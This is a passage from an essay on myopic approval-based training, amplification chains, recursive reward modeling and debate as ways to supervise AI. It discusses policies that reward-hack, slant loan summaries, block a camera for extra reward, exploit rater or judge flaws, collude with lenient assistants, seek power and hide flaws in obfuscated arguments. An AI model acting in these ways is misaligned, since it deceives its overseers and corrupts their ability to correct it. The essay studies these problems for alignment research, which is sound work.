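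No reward in this process depends on whether a loan decision matched its label. A copy gets its reward when the rater judges its answer, so it can't gain by influencing later ratings. It also gets no reward when the rater approves the policy's step, so it doesn't share the reward that can lead a lenient assistant and a careless policy to collude.

### Where the extra foresight comes from

Most of the extra foresight comes from more thinking. Suppose the rater spends ten minutes on each judgment and consults five copies. Suppose also that each copy has learned to answer as well as a rater who spent ten minutes and consulted five copies from the round before. After $k$ such rounds, one judgment draws on

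$$1 + 5 + 5^2 + \dots + 5^k$$

ten-minute pieces of thinking. For $k=3$ that makes 156 pieces, or 26 hours, although the rater still spends only ten minutes. The numbers are invented and optimistic, since no model learns its rater's judgment perfectly.

A helper that thinks harder can work out what follows from the facts it has, but it can't learn facts that only results would show. This limit protects well on the loan task, where a gloomy summary of an English applicant is rewarded only because the labels are biased. Helpers that have never seen the labels have no evidence of that bias. The protection is weaker in Camera Dropbox, because a helper that knows the rules can work out that blocking the camera lets a second box go in. If the rater asks which move will earn the most reward, the helper can recommend the hack without having seen any results. The rater would do better to ask whether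 the move serves the designers' purpose.

Language models also have some knowledge of outcomes from their initial training data, which include many accounts of what worked and what didn't. Keeping outcomes out of later training doesn't remove that knowledge, but it does stop the helper from learning which quirks of the particular task raise the score.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, worked out what such a process would tend towards if training were perfect. If each model imitated the rater's own answers, the result would be an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Training on approval would instead produce a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model gives the answer that a rater advised by an older model will like best. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that this second tree is safe, because any model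 in it might be gaming the rater's approval. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has pointed out that this can happen without any model planning it, because training can favor a line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in the rater's judgment.

That would be a single-step reward hack, repeated at every level. It is a serious problem but a different one from leakage, because advice that pleases a rater has no systematic connection with a higher score later. Hubinger mentions a possible fix, in which the rater scores the model's answer by how far it is from what the rater would have done before seeing it. This removes the reward for being persuasive, but also for any idea the rater wouldn't have had.

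The process is also expensive. Christiano estimated that if the rater costs ten times as much to run as the policy, developers can afford to rate fewer than a tenth of the policy's actions. A model would have to predict the remaining ratings, and the policy could learn to exploit that model's mistakes unless developers kept correcting the model with new ratings.

### Helpers trained on longer tasks

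*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar chain called recursive reward modeling, whose helpers can have longer horizons. A reward model learns from a person's feedback which results the person wants, and reinforcement learning trains an agent to produce them. That agent then helps the person evaluate the work of the next agent, which has a harder task. If the next agent writes a fantasy novel, for example, the helpers might summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose.

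These agents are not myopic in the strict sense. Leike and colleagues want the person to judge results and let each agent work out which of its steps produced them. They see this as an advantage because some kinds of step-by-step feedback require the person to know roughly how to do the task. Hubinger also describes the method as non-myopic and thinks it could solve problems that are difficult for approval-based training.

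Leakage depends on when a helper's reward stops. In the basic design, the person judges the plot summary itself, so the helper may plan over the several steps of writing it but gains nothing from what the novel-writing agent does next. Its horizon would be much longer if the person waited to see whether the advice worked out. Leike and colleagues suggest that a helper could propose how to divide up an evaluation and that feedback on its proposal could come from "downstream real-world outcomes", which would make it an outcome-trained assistant. They also think it may be more practical to train all the agents jointly, perhaps with shared parameters. Hubinger warns that agents that value the final output differently might compete for control of the chain.

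Developers could keep the short-horizon helpers and train only the final policy myopically. Leike and colleagues describe how an agent may push an aspect of its work in an undesirable direction if the evaluation leaves that aspect out. Training only the final policy myopically would reduce the harm from this problem. For example, if nobody evaluates the tone of loan summaries, myopic training with helpers that have no information about the score gives the policy no incentive to slant the tone.

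Leike and colleagues also ask whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next, and this applies equally to Christiano's chain. As a simple model, suppose each round adds new mistakes at a rate $\delta$ and multiplies the old error rate $e_k$ by $c$:

$$e_{k+1} = c\,e_k + \delta$$

If the error rate starts at zero and $\delta = 2\%$, it never exceeds 4% when $c = 0.5$, but it reaches 26% after five rounds when $c = 1.5$. To keep errors from growing, Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents and training agents to look for mistakes. Nobody appears to have measured $c$ for a chain that advises human raters.

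### Paying a second assistant to object

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives an assistant a direct reason to look for another's mistakes. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

Debaters could argue over whether a rater should approve a particular loan summary. They may plan several arguments ahead, but their rewards end with the verdict, so they gain nothing from what the policy does afterwards. Richard Ngo, who is otherwise critical of myopic training, counts debate as myopic for this reason.

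When the two assistants have opposed rewards, they can't both gain by being lenient toward the policy. If one praises a slanted summary, the other gains by showing that the tone changes with the applicant's nationality. But it must first notice the slant, and two copies of the same model may both miss it. Both assistants can also learn to exploit the same weakness in the judge, such as a liking for confident language, because an assistant that doesn't will lose to one that does. Each still wins about half the time, so their average rewards would not reveal the problem.

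The question put to the debaters also matters. Suppose they have learned from old loan records, and the rater asks which summary will lead to more decisions that match the labels. The slanted summary will, so the debater defending it has the better case and should win. To keep outcomes from influencing the debate, developers have to ask about the merits of the step and train the debaters without those records.

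Even with the right question, a flaw gets past the debate if the opponent misses it or the judge rejects a correct objection. If the opponent finds the flaw with probability $f$, and the judge then accepts the objection with probability $v$, the flaw survives with probability

$$1 - fv$$

With $f = 0.8$ and $v = 0.7$, that is 44%.

Experiments show that either number can be the bottleneck. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the first model's defense of its answer. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five combinations of models, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling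 right answers from wrong ones, and the judge became less likely to check anything itself. In one combination, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

A single criticism helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals, so raters could get this kind of help without a full debate. But the critics' mistakes were mostly endorsements of wrong answers, so when the critic shared the first model's error, the judge often heard no objection. Requiring the critic to disagree would guarantee an objection, but the critic would then have to argue for a falsehood whenever the answer was right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. So if two copies of a model share a false belief, the copy defending that belief may be more persuasive. The study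 used subjective questions with no agreed answers, so it couldn't measure the effect on accuracy.

Debate made human judges more accurate in two recent studies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single AI adviser arguing for one assigned answer didn't help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain of 6.9% on claims about COVID-19, and a single adviser didn't help there either.

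An accuracy of 57.6% would make a poor training reward, since guessing gets 50%. Groups of judges did better, reaching 65.3% with a weighted vote. But when a group of similar judges discussed the debate, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

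None of these experiments trained the debaters, so they show whether arguments help a judge but not what debaters learn from opposed rewards. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train the debaters. Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge and raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking after debate training than after standard training on AI feedback.

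A debater can also defend a false claim with an argument so long and complicated that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this the obfuscated argument problem and reports progress on it from a method called prover-estimator debate. One side breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. A rater would need such protection most when the case for a step depends on many claims about the future.

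### What raters learn from experience

Making the assistant short-sighted doesn't remove the long-term pressure that comes from the raters themselves. Dai asked Christiano why raters couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale they couldn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that a policy that never took them would fall behind its competitors. He conceded that raters sometimes expect an action to go well only because similar actions have gone well before. He thought people could hardly do without this kind of reasoning, but he also thought it could bring the risk back even if raters never saw the results of the current action.

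Dai gave an example in which a person protects a network using an imperfect attack detector. The person tries many defenses, and one of them happens to stop the detector from reporting attacks. That defense appears to work very well, so the person uses it more. A rater with the same experience would approve the defense when a policy proposed it, even with no assistant involved.

On the loan task, raters might notice that cautious summaries of certain applicants tend to precede correct decisions. How quickly they could notice depends on the effect's size. If a slanted tone raised the share of matching decisions from 70% to 100%, the difference would reach two standard errors after about ten summaries of each kind. If it raised the share only to 75%, raters would need about 640 of each kind and a careful record. An assistant trained on old cases could easily learn the smaller effect. Barring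 such assistants therefore keeps out the faint patterns, which raters are also least likely to recognize as suspicious, but not the obvious ones.

Developers could also avoid telling raters how their cases turned out. Raters would then have less chance to learn a hack from the results, but also less chance to learn from honest mistakes.

### Who does the planning?

In 2020 Ngo argued that the benefits of myopic training didn't justify the extra work for the supervisor. For example, AlphaGo's developers needed only a simple program that could tell who had won. Training it on approval would have required someone to understand the merits of each move first, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

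He also doubted that the extra work would make the policy safer. Suppose a rater approves whatever actions they expect to lead to more berries. Gaining power helps an agent collect berries, so approval would teach it to seek power, just as a reward for berries would. Ngo accepted that a rater might be unable to predict the policy's behavior in enough detail for the policy to manipulate them. But he thought such a rater couldn't supervise difficult engineering either. The rater would need very detailed predictions to reward the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before launch.

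Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, agreed that myopic training doesn't necessarily make a policy think short-sightedly. He defended training on approval because small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the highest-reward outcome, while small errors in approval are unlikely to do the same. For example, a rater who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove. He also mentioned a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go in circles to collect points, which a person judging each move wouldn't have approved of. When Ngo asked how anyone could supervise a game like Go this way, Shah pointed to debate and to iterated amplification, which includes Christiano's bootstrapping. Both aim to make the overseer more capable than the agent it judges. Ngo agreed that much depends on how well amplification works.

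Another participant, Alex Turner, added that many nearly independent approvals would have to fit together to produce a dangerous policy. Ngo replied that the approvals wouldn't be independent, because the rater would judge every action by the same expected result.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a hack takes five steps and the rater wrongly favors each one with a probability of 10%. If the errors are independent, the rater will favor all five with a probability of

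$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. If the same error lies behind all five approvals, the probability is 10%. An assistant that forecasts the final score creates exactly this kind of shared error, because it favors every step of a successful hack for the same reason. A rater who considers each step on its merits is closer to Turner's case, although the policy will find some of that rater's errors during training. Shah's defense is therefore much stronger for raters whose assistants have never learned from outcomes.

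### Keeping approval without the bootstrapping

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that iterated amplification could produce very powerful AI but thinks that the idea of approval may be worth saving. He describes two difficulties raised earlier by Abram Demski. A powerful agent would consider billions or trillions of plans, so a learned model of the rater would have to judge them, and that model might come to differ from the real rater. And if a plan relied on concepts that the rater had never heard of, neither the rater nor the model could evaluate it.

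Byrnes finds a partial answer in human pride. A man who admires an honest friend may reject a plan to deceive that friend because he imagines the friend being appalled. The plan might succeed and impress the real friend, but that doesn't make it more attractive to the man now. Approval in MONA has a similar advantage, since the rater gives it before the step can influence their judgment.

A commenter asked what would correct this imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good, since it gets no feedback from reality. Byrnes answered that he had no complete plan. The same objection applies to any design that keeps outcomes out of training, because outcomes are the best evidence that the raters' approval has gone wrong. Developers can still examine outcomes to decide whether a system is fit for use. But if they keep replacing assistants until the outcomes look good, this selection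 brings back the long-term incentive.

### The cost of keeping outcomes out

An assistant that has never learned from outcomes can help raters understand more plans, but it cannot recognize a good plan when the only evidence for it is that it works. Aspirin, for example, was sold for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. During that time, an assistant without trial results would have had little reason to recommend it.

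Leike and colleagues say that creative solutions like AlphaGo's move 37 are hard to tell apart from exploits. Training on results can produce both, since nobody has to understand either kind of strategy in advance.

Short-sighted helpers could in principle have found move 37 by reasoning alone, because the rules of Go determine who wins. AlphaZero, a later Go program, works somewhat like Christiano's chain. It searches through many possible continuations before each move, and it is trained to make its quick first choice match the result of the search. But it learned to evaluate unfinished positions from the results of its own games. Without evaluations learned this way, helpers would have to rely on human opinions of each position or examine far more continuations. With ten plausible moves at each turn, looking 20 moves ahead would mean examining $10^{20}$ continuations.

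Ngo described a compromise he called semi-myopia, in which the rater watches the whole attempt before scoring each step. The rater then doesn't have to predict the results, but Ngo acknowledged that the policy has more opportunity to manipulate the rater. MONA's developers rule out semi-myopia for that reason. Heath's gridworld results suggest that relying on weak predictions also has a drawback.

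Whether the protection is worth the cost depends on how often an unexplained success is genuine. Suppose an outcome-trained assistant recommends steps that nobody can explain. A share $g$ of them are real improvements worth $G$ each, and the rest are exploits that cost $L$ each. Approving them all pays on average only if

$$g > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If an exploit does as much harm as an improvement does good, more than half of the steps must be genuine improvements for the overall effect to be positive. If it does 20 times as much harm, more than 95% must be. In Go, the final result is exactly what the players want, so nearly every move that wins more games is a real improvement. Keeping results out of training there would sacrifice many improvements and prevent very little harm. On the loan task, the extra score comes from discrimination, so the designers lose nothing they want by keeping the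 loan results away from the assistant.
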